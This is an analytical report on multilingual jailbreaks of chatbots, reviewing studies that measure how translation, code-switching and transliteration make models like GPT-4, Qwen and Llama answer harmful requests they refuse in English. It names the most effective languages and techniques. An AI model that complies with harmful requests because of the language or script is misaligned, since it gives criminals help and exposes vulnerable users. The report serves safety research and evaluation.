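# Non-English jailbreaks of general-purpose chatbots: criminal use and the multilingual safety gap

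## How chatbots learn to refuse, and what makes a language low-resource

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a fraud or a weapon. Many jailbreaks depend on elaborate wording, but a multilingual jailbreak can be as simple as writing the request in a language other than English or mixing languages within one message (code-switching). A chatbot that would refuse the request in English sometimes answers it in this form, as GPT-4 did with translated requests in 2023. People all over the world use the same few chatbots, so the weakness matters to ordinary speakers of these languages as well as to people trying to evade the rules.

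Models can refuse fewer harmful requests in a language they understand poorly, even though poor understanding might be expected to make them worse at every task, including harmful ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in the languages with the most text on the web, but only 43.9% in those with the least. In the languages with the least text, they also refused about one in ten harmless requests. That low rate doesn't prove the harmless answers were any good, but it does rule out the possibility that the models simply refused whatever they couldn't parse.

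These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial chatbots, and the requests were translated with Google Translate, so the size of the drop may well differ in the products most people use. The explanation for the pattern starts with the order in which a model learns its abilities and its refusals.

### From web text to refusals

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model learns grammar, facts and considerable translation ability this way, but the training objective does not cover which requests it should answer.

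English dominates the training text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes the web data behind one family of open models, reports that English makes up 58.2% of the documents in its processed crawl. The rest still contains enough text for a model to work in dozens of languages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example requests with good answers and continues training the model on them, using the same next-token method but far less data. Some of the requests are harmful, and the good answer to those is a refusal.

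Examples show the model one acceptable answer, but not which of two answers people would rather have. For that, developers use preference training. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers *a* and *b* to request *x* the scores *r*(*x*, *a*) and *r*(*x*, *b*), the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers *a* is

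1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of being preferred. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Raters tend to prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful answer when it isn't, so the scores should teach the chatbot to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In this report, "refusal training" means the parts of both stages that teach a model to decline.

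Everything after pretraining depends on somebody producing examples or judgements in a particular language. If raters only compared English answers, the reward model's score for an answer in Yoruba is an extrapolation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, states that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of well-supplied languages. The brief gives no figures, so the claim can't be checked, but it is still some evidence because it comes from people in a position to know.

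*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models acquire their multilingual ability in pretraining and that later safety training doesn't regulate it properly. As a result, models can use more languages than they reliably refuse in. This explains why a gap exists but leaves how it varies between languages largely unexplained, since refusals learned mostly from English do carry over to other languages, but unevenly.

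### The guard around the model

Many developers pair a chatbot's main model with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both, and blocks what it scores as harmful. Developers train guards on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text, so a guard can have language gaps of its own. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a shortage of such examples, which makes the boundary between jailbreaks and innocent prompts less clear in low-resource languages. The corpus built for that paper covers 11 languages with 2,232 benign samples and 1,239 jailbreaks, which is not much data for learning the boundary in each language.

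The model and the guard can fail separately. Suppose that in some language the model answers 40% of harmful requests and the guard misses a quarter of those answers. Then 10% of the requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. A tester who sees only the 10% can't tell which component needs repair, and another company that runs the same model without the guard gets the full 40%. The guard may well be weak in the same languages as the model, because a language with little web text probably has few labelled examples too.

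The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the decline outside English comes from the underlying models, the classifiers around them, or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Aziz and colleagues tested models without the surrounding classifiers, so their percentages describe refusal training alone and may not apply to finished products.

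### What counts as low-resource

To compare languages, researchers need some measure of how much text a model saw in each. Developers usually keep their training mixtures to themselves. The common substitute is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds much of the pretraining data in the field. Deng and colleagues took over these lines from earlier work, and Aziz and colleagues use the same ones:

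- high-resource: more than 1% of Common Crawl (German, Japanese, Russian)
- medium-resource: 0.1% to 1% (Arabic, Hindi, Korean)
- low-resource: less than 0.1% (Burmese, Swahili, Yoruba)

The percentages are rough. Common Crawl runs a language detector over its HTML pages and counts each page under its main language. The detector recognises only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so most languages don't appear in the figures. Every page counts equally, regardless of length, and *Lost in Translation* (2023) points out that web data in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all. Developers also filter the archive in different ways before they train on it.

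A tier label means very little for languages near a cutoff. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) puts Vietnamese at 0.99% and classifies it as medium-resource, whereas Deng and colleagues classified it as high-resource. In the figures for the European Union's official languages in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), Estonian has 0.13% and counts as medium-resource, while Latvian has 0.09% and counts as low-resource. That difference is no reason to expect a chatbot to treat the two very differently. The tiers are useful at the extremes, since English has 43.8% in the same figures and Maltese 0.004%, a ratio of about ten thousand to one.

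An older scheme sorts languages by two counts instead of one. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues counted each language's labelled datasets in two large catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, a proxy for the amount of raw text, and found that the languages fell into six clusters.

| Class | Their name | Resources | Languages | Speakers |
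|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost no text or datasets | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion |
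| 5 | The Winners | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The weak point of Joshi and colleagues' classes is their reliance on Wikipedia. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that Common Crawl is a better measure of how low-resource a language is, provided the language identification is reliable, and proposes revising the classes accordingly. That seems right for chatbots, whose pretraining draws on the wider web. But a language's share of Common Crawl doesn't measure labelled data, which fine-tuning and guards need. The classes do take it into account. The two schemes sometimes disagree. Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3, while Deng and colleagues put it in the lowest Common Crawl tier.

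### Speakers don't settle it

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Bengali, for example, has 285 million native speakers by Deng and colleagues' count. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) gives speaker numbers and Joshi classes for several languages. Yoruba has 47 million speakers and is in class 2, Tajik has 8.4 million and is in class 1, and Belarusian has the fewest of the three, 5.1 million, but is in class 3.

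A language's resource class depends on how much text in it a crawler can find and whether anyone has built datasets for it. Joshi and colleagues open with two languages that have 29 million and 18 million native speakers but about 2 million and 5,500 Wikipedia articles, respectively. How endangered a language is does not predict its class either. UNESCO rates Belarusian as vulnerable and Tajik as not endangered.

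Refusals seem to track the amount of text in a language more than its number of speakers, at least in this small sample. On Qwen2.5-14B, the open model that Ivanova tested, they held up far better in Belarusian than in Yoruba or Tajik. But Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and a model may learn some of its Belarusian from Russian text, which a count of Belarusian pages would not include. Tajik also has a relative with plenty of text, Persian, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic script and Persian the Arabic one. Three languages are too few to separate these influences.

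### By accident and on purpose

Deng and colleagues describe two ways people encounter the gap. In the unintentional scenario, an ordinary speaker writes in her own language and meets a weaker safeguard without knowing it. Their example is a question about self-harm, which ChatGPT declined in English and Chinese but answered in Thai and Swahili. The person at risk there is the user, who isn't attacking the system. In the intentional scenario, someone picks a language because the safeguard is weaker in it.

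To test the two scenarios, they assembled 315 harmful requests in English and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They named the collection MultiJail. They submitted the translations unchanged for the unintentional scenario and added a widely shared English jailbreak text to each translation for the intentional one.

The labels fit the tests imperfectly. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs a harmful request through a translation service and submits the result is acting on purpose, but that person's input looks exactly like the input in the "unintentional" test. The scenarios differ in motive, which chat logs seldom record. Criminal cases present the same difficulty, since a message in Russian may only mean that its author speaks Russian.

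The distinction also changes which failure rate matters. A Bengali speaker faces the failure rate in Bengali, but someone who can switch languages at will needs the safeguards to fail in only one. Without the added jailbreak text, the version of ChatGPT that Deng and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 10.19% of requests on average across the nine languages, but 44.76% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one language. An average over languages therefore describes the risk to ordinary users fairly well but badly understates what a determined person could get.

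### Counting refusals

Most experiments report one or more of four rates. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, by the study's own definition of harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Refusal selectivity, the measure Aziz and colleagues favour, is the harmful refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate.

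The counts below are invented. They stand for a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of three languages.

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 16 | 70 | 70 |
| Harmful requests: garbled or off-topic answer | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| Harmful refusal rate | 90% | 45% | 45% |
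| Attack success rate | 8% | 35% | 35% |
| Over-refusal | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Refusal selectivity (points) | 88 | 40 | 5 |

In Language B, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to 80% because a fifth of the replies were neither refusals nor useful answers. Studies count such replies differently. Deng and colleagues classify them as "invalid". Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, which would give Language B a score of 55% instead of 35% for the same replies. Garbled replies are more common in languages the model handles badly, so the choice of rule alone can widen or narrow the apparent gap between languages.

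Languages B and C look the same on harmful requests, but in Language C the model refuses almost as many harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Yoruba, where Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 3.7 points. The small gap suggests that the model refuses Yoruba requests largely regardless of their content, so the 43.5% figure alone probably overstates how well its safeguard works.

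## Experiments that put the same harmful request in different languages

The most direct way to measure the gap is to change only the language of a request. Researchers translate a fixed list of harmful English requests, send every version to the model in a fresh conversation, and score all the replies by the same rule. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, but every language gets the same ones, so the choice of requests alone can't make one language look worse.

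Translation is the weak point of this design. A machine translation may soften a request or change its meaning, and this probably happens more often in languages with little training text. Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, asked ChatGPT questions about crime in 121 languages. In some languages, ChatGPT took a question about laundering money literally and explained how to clean banknotes with soap. That reply is hardly a safety failure, even though ChatGPT didn't refuse.

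The margin of error also depends on the number of requests tested. If a model answers half of 520 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points in either direction. With 47 requests, it is about 14 points.

Several of the studies also take their requests from AdvBench, a public collection of short English instructions to do something harmful. Because the collection is public, developers can train their models on it. If any developer did so only in English, its models would refuse these requests unusually well in English, and the measured gap between languages would be larger than the gap for requests that aren't on the list.

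### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put all 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them into replies that engaged with the harmful request, refusals, and replies too garbled or irrelevant to count as either. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English. The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages is 79%, but the rate for each individual language was far lower.

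| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| At least one of the four | 79.04% | | |

The 79% counts a request as answered if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four languages. The average for one language is 35%. If success in one language had no bearing on success in another, and the four rates were *p*₁ to *p*₄, the combined rate would be

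1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

which comes to 84% here. Had the same requests got through everywhere, the combined rate would have stayed at Zulu's 53%. The measured 79% is much nearer to the independent case. So no fixed set of requests was getting past GPT-4, and a request that failed in one language still had a fair chance in the next.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, compares the combined rate of 79% for low-resource languages with a rate of under 15% for high-resource ones. The second figure is for languages taken one at a time, so the two are not directly comparable. The combined rates are 79% for the four low-resource languages, 22% for the four medium-resource ones and 11% for the four high-resource ones. The gap is still large when only the worst single language in each group is counted,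 at 53%, 13% and 7%.

The same problem affects Yong and colleagues' comparison with other jailbreaks, which concludes that translation does as well as the best known methods or better. A widely shared English jailbreak text got harmful answers to 55.77% of the same requests, with one attempt per request. Translating into the single most effective language, also with one attempt per request, worked about as well.

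Counting every non-refusal as a success would have raised the rate for Hmong from 29% to 95%. The additional replies were of little use to an attacker, because GPT-4 often only named the language or translated the request into English.

Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4, and the version of ChatGPT then in use, on MultiJail's 315 requests. In an earlier pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones, but the rates in the full test were far lower.

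| Unsafe answers | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4, request alone | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak text | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak text | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% |

The pilot requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which included them because their wording tends to get past safeguards. The other 300 came from a collection of people's attempts to provoke an Anthropic model, and ChatGPT refused most of those more readily. A rate from one of these experiments is therefore meaningful only for that experiment's list of requests.

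Deng and colleagues conclude from the request-only results that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali, in which it gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of requests. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, average 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's low-resource rate falls less when Bengali is excluded, to 8.9%. Three languages per tier provide weak evidence of a trend, although the pilot, which tested ten per tier, had results in the same direction.

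The trend disappears once the English jailbreak text is added. ChatGPT was then slightly safer in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, and it gave unsafe answers to 72% of requests in English. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text largely determines the model's response, so the language has little effect. Translating the request still raised the unsafe rate by an average of 9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4 across the nine languages. An attacker who tried every language would get an unsafe answer to 99.37% of requests from ChatGPT and 79.05% from GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is nearly identical to the one from Yong and colleagues, but this is a coincidence because they used no jailbreak text.

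GPT-4 was safer than ChatGPT in every non-English row of the table. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024), however, found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when the request came inside one of seven jailbreak templates, but not markedly better when it didn't. Developers knew about the templates, which people were sharing openly, and may have trained against them specifically.

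The two main studies of 2023 look far apart, with GPT-4 at 79% in one and 10% in the other for low-resource languages. In fact they agree well. Six languages appear in both, and the harmful-answer rates for GPT-4 without any jailbreak text are close:

| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
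| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

Only Thai differs by more than 2 points, even though the teams used different requests, translators and scoring. This is about as good a replication as the field has. The 79% figure is so much higher than the 10% figure because it counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages, and because the languages tested have even less text. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses Common Crawl figures in which Swahili makes up 0.0095% of the archive and Zulu 0.0011%. Both are low-resource languages, but GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6% of requests in Swahili and 53% in Zulu.

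### Small open models in 2026

Aziz and colleagues used this design at a larger scale, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each of 23 languages. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell 9 points from the high-resource tier to the medium one, and another 35 points from the medium tier to the low one, which consists of languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

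| Model | Harmful refused: high | Medium | Low | Harmless refused: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Yoruba accounts for much of the low-resource languages' refusals of harmless requests. Without it, their average refusal rate for harmless requests falls from just under 10% to 6.5%, while the rate for harmful requests stays at 43.9%. In the other five low-resource languages, the models were mostly willing to answer and often failed to make an exception for harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones.

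Refusal rates also varied widely between models. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful requests, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. All three were given the same translations, so the 63-point gap between Gemma and Qwen must come from how the developers built the models, not from the wording or the amount of Swahili on the web. There were also exceptions among high-resource languages. Llama refused only 57.0% of requests in Japanese, less than its average for medium-resource languages.

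GPT-4o-mini labeled which replies were refusals. Humans checked 600 of its labels and found that most of its errors were replies wrongly labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than these.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen, as well as a third open model, Aya-Expanse-8B. Their benchmark pairs each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless one of similar length and structure, in 18 languages that they sort into four resource tiers of their own. With plain translation, Llama's attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to nearly 80% in the bottom one, where Qwen's rate was about 55% and Aya's about 35%. Swahili was again an outlier, at 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, although it is in the third tier.

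Two models appear in both studies, so the results can be checked against each other. Ifebi and colleagues count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so the comparable number from Aziz and colleagues is 100% minus the refusal rate.

| Harmful requests not refused | Ifebi and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Swahili | 96% | 77% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 75% | 57% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 100% | 79% |
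| Llama, Hindi | 15% | 33% |

The two teams' results differ by roughly 20 points each time, and not always in the same direction. Both teams used Google Translate, so the most likely reasons are the different scoring models and the partly different lists. Both found a large gap in low-resource languages, but the exact percentage for any one language and model is not very reliable.

Ifebi and colleagues also report that safety breaks down abruptly. They classify each combination of language and prompting technique by whether the model mostly refuses or mostly complies. In the top two language tiers, the models mostly refused in 75% to 88% of combinations. In the third tier, this fell to 50% for Qwen and 31% for the other two models. Aziz and colleagues also found a sharp drop, but lower down the scale. Hindi, for instance, is in Ifebi and colleagues' third tier but in Aziz and colleagues'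 medium tier, which held up fairly well. The results differ partly because Ifebi and colleagues' combinations include mixed-language and transliterated prompts as well as plain translations.

In experiments of this design, some of what looks like an effect of language may be an effect of translation. In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues put the translated requests through another round of machine translation that ended in the same language. The attack success rate rose from 14% to 51% for Aya in Korean and from 15% to 48% for Llama in Hindi, although only the wording had changed. They suggest that the rewording makes the model less able to recognize harm. But repeated machine translation can also remove the harmful meaning from a request, in which case the model was right not to refuse. A count of non-refusals can't distinguish these explanations.

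### Commercial models in 2026

Two papers from 2026 cover commercial models, though by then most of these were no longer their developers' newest.

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models through the developers' own interfaces: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2. They used English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Translation alone mostly failed to produce harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language across the models was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089).

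That null result is weak evidence. Of more than 300 requests, the team kept only the 47 whose translations scored exceptionally well on three measures of quality. A moderate gap could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The filter may also have favoured short, simple requests, which machines translate best.

Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 7.94% of harmful requests translated into Swahili, and to 83.49% when the English jailbreak text was added. Marx and Dunaiski see a great improvement since 2023, but they mistakenly compare their results with the 83.49%. They tested translated requests alone, so the correct comparison is with the 7.94%, which left little room for improvement.

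The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Zulu requests in 2023, while none of the seven models in the newer test exceeded 17.4%. The two tests used different requests, but GPT-4's rates on both sets were similar in the languages that can be compared. The decline is therefore probably real, at least for requests that were simply translated and for the models tested.

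Marx and Dunaiski also replayed 55 conversations in which the harmful aim is spread over several messages. English was the least safe language in this test, the reverse of the usual pattern. Averaged over the models, the harmful response rate was 72.7% in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa. But the conversations came from a collection of 537 that had already succeeded in English, which favored a higher rate in that language. The models also produced more gibberish in Xhosa and Zulu.

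Native speakers then replaced the machine translations, and the rates in Xhosa and Zulu rose by 12 to 13 points. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that bad translation, not a stronger safeguard, had kept the rates down in those languages. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the rate in English, which needed no translation, rose too, by 15 points. Unlike the replayed scripts, the speakers adapted their messages to the model's replies. They also tested only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had resisted best. The paper gives two different average rates for the human testers, 75.8% in the results and 77.1% in the conclusion.

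A larger study, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), sent over 45,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages to GPT-4o, two versions of Grok, two Cohere models, Sarvam 1 (built for Indian languages), and six open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. When the models had to state their decision in a fixed format, the "jailbreak success rate" ranged from 51% for GPT-4o to 96% for Sarvam 1. When they could reply freely, the rate was close to 100% for every model.

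Pattnayak and Chowdhuri got those numbers by wrapping ordinary, harmless tasks based on Wikipedia passages in the kind of wording that jailbreaks use. A model that carries out the task counts as jailbroken, so the numbers do not measure harmful answers. A rate near 100% means that the models almost always did harmless work despite suspicious phrasing, which is arguably what they should do.

The benchmark does include 1,800 harmful requests in the fixed-format part, without the jailbreak wording. For most models, at most 2% of the replies contained a planted marker or a word from a list of unsafe terms. A word list will miss some harmful answers, so the true share may be higher. Sarvam 1 reached 39%, and fewer than a fifth of its replies followed the format. Its full name, Sarvam 1 Base, suggests that it may have had little or no refusal training. The benchmark's 12 languages don't include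 English, so it can't show a gap relative to English. Lemofouet and colleagues nevertheless cite the benchmark as evidence of jailbreaks, without mentioning the harmless tasks.

The studies so far compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Harmful requests per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 1 commercial | 12 | 520 |
| Deng and colleagues | 2 commercial | 9 | 315 |
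| Aziz and colleagues | 3 open, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 22 | 572 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | 3 open, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 17 | 385 |
| Marx and Dunaiski | 7 commercial | 4 | 47 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 5 commercial, 7 others | 12 (no English) | 155 |

The evidence is weakest for commercial models, where it would matter most. The large, careful comparisons from 2026 all cover small open models, and the only comparison of commercial models against an English baseline uses 47 plain requests.

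### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri point out that South Asian users often switch languages within a message and write their own language in Latin letters. A safeguard that works only on textbook Hindi in Devanagari would fail many Hindi speakers.

Puttaparthi and colleagues ran an early test of mixing languages within a prompt. They wrote 30 questions about federal crimes in the United States and asked ChatGPT each one in 121 languages, for a total of 3,630 questions. ChatGPT refused 46.3%, gave practical help with 5.07%, and misunderstood or replied incoherently to 36.9%. They then translated part of each of the 1,681 refused questions back into English. ChatGPT now answered 54 of them (3.2%) but misunderstood 217 (12.9%).

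Mixing unlocked some answers and spoiled four times as many. The test could only find new failures because it left out the questions that ChatGPT had answered the first time, some of which it might well have refused after mixing. The team also didn't ask the refused questions again unchanged, so a few of the 54 may only reflect how ChatGPT's replies to the same question vary. The topic mattered more than the language. One question, about spying for another country, accounts for 16 of the 54, and no language accounts for more than three.

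They also added English jailbreak texts to samples of refused questions. ChatGPT then answered 18% to 26% of the questions, depending on how the sample used languages. As Deng and colleagues also found, the jailbreak text had a much larger effect than the choice of language.

Later work found that mixing languages within a request was much more effective. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested ten models with requests that combined up to ten languages. These succeeded 46.7% more often than standard attacks in English. The paper's wording suggests a relative increase, so a model that answered 30% of the English attacks would answer about 44% of the mixed ones. Song and colleagues also mixed languages within a prompt and reported success rates of 67.23% on GPT-3.5 and 40.34% on GPT-4, according to a summary by Lemofouet and colleagues.

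These results and the early ChatGPT test conflict less than they seem to. Yoo and colleagues compared mixed requests with English ones, where refusal is strongest. Puttaparthi and colleagues started from translations that ChatGPT had already refused, so getting an answer was harder. Models that understand more languages are also less confused by mixed prompts, so better multilingual ability may have made mixing more useful to an attacker. No study has tested this by running one set of mixed prompts on successive versions of a model.

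The mixed prompts in *Minionese* are English requests with some words translated. Their success rates varied less by resource tier than those of fully translated prompts. Aya, for example, failed to refuse 62% of the mixed requests in both Yoruba and Zulu, compared with an average of about 35% for fully translated requests in that tier. Keeping most of each prompt in English, the language with the most refusal training, did not restore refusals.

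Ifebi and colleagues report that Llama failed to refuse mixed requests 82% of the time in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, compared with 100% and 97% for full translations. These figures don't support their description of mixing as the strongest technique in the lowest tier.

Transliteration produced the most uneven results. When Ifebi and colleagues converted translated requests into Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 97% to 99% of those in Chinese, Korean and Hindi. For the same Hindi requests in their usual script, the rate was 15%. In several languages that already use Latin letters, the rate fell to nearly zero. They conclude that the script, not the resource tier, determines whether transliteration works.

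The high success rates are consistent enough across the three models to take seriously, but the near-zero rates are harder to believe. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it should change very little, yet Qwen's success rate fell from 75% to 0%. A faulty conversion could explain that, as could a scoring model that treats "I don't understand" as a refusal. The reported drops from the English baseline are also inconsistent. A 38-point drop to 0% in Yoruba implies a baseline of 38%, but the 48-point drop reported for Russian on the same model requires a baseline of at least 48%.

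In *IndicJR*, transliteration seems to have the opposite effect. In the fixed-format test, models complied 75.5% of the time when requests were in native scripts, 41.6% when they were in Latin letters and 48.8% when the two alternated. In an Odia example from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, several models answered a dangerous question in the native script but often refused its romanised form.

But the percentages again refer to harmless tasks, and a malformed reply counts as an abstention. A model that reads romanised text poorly will make more formatting mistakes, which lowers its "jailbreak" rate without making it safer. It could also miss the harm in a real request for the same reason, as the *Minionese* results suggest. So both findings can be true, and neither shows that chatbots are safe for people who write romanised text.

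### Criminal benefit and causes

An attack success rate does not measure what a criminal would gain. The requests are mostly single sentences that researchers wrote or collected for testing, and a reply can count as harmful even if it contains only what a web search would find. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's answers to translated requests were less detailed than its answers to the English jailbreak text.

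The benefit of switching languages also depends on how well English works. In 2023 the English jailbreak text worked on GPT-4 about as well as the most effective single language, and it needed no translation. In the 2026 conversations, English had the highest average rate of any language when the exchanges ran automatically. An attacker fluent in English may have had little reason to use Zulu. These experiments can't show whether any attackers did, because only researchers and the testers they recruited took part.

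The design also cannot identify the cause of the gap. Switching from English to Zulu simultaneously changes the amount of pretraining text, the number of refusal examples, how the text is tokenized and the quality of the translation. In a commercial service, it may also change how well the guard works. Resource tier correlates with all of these, but it cannot explain the 63-point spread between models in Swahili. To separate the causes, researchers have to change a model's training while holding the language fixed, or examine its internal activations, as Aziz and colleagues and Ifebi and colleagues later did.

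## Whether the answers are usable and the scores reliable

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request in Zulu may still give a useless answer. If its Zulu is too weak for it to detect the harm in the request, it may also be too weak for a correct and specific answer. This is the main objection to the translation experiments. Most of them count a reply as a success if the model engages with the request, or merely doesn't refuse, so vague or wrong instructions count as much as good ones.

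The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Instructions for making something dangerous are useless if a key detail is wrong, but an inaccurate insult can still hurt, and a clumsy reply that encourages self-harm is still dangerous. Even if the objection held entirely for criminal use, much of the risk to ordinary speakers would remain.

### Re-testing a translated request

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one of the results behind the 79% figure from Yong and colleagues, who had printed the beginning of an answer in which GPT-4 seemed to explain, in Scots Gaelic, how to make an explosive. Souly and colleagues sent the same request and printed three full answers. All three began much like the original, but none contained useful information about explosives.

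That answers the question for this request, but it doesn't show how many of the other Gaelic answers were equally empty. Both teams also used Google Translate to turn the answers back into English, which may have made some details less clear.

Souly and colleagues then built StrongREJECT, a benchmark that gives credit for usefulness. Its 313 harmful requests fall into six categories, and the leading models refused all of them. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, which makes the answers easy to check but also means that a perfect score doesn't prove the model gave a criminal anything new.

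A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (1) or not (0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Under the rubric, a non-refusal rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375. A study that only counted non-refusals would count it as a complete success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the rubric.

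To check the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate replies from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translations, until their $2,500 budget ran out. They compared the ratings of 1,361 replies with the scores from automatic methods.

| Scoring method | Average overstatement (0–1 scale) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 |
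| Judge model asked whether the reply is a refusal | 0.354 | 0.407 |
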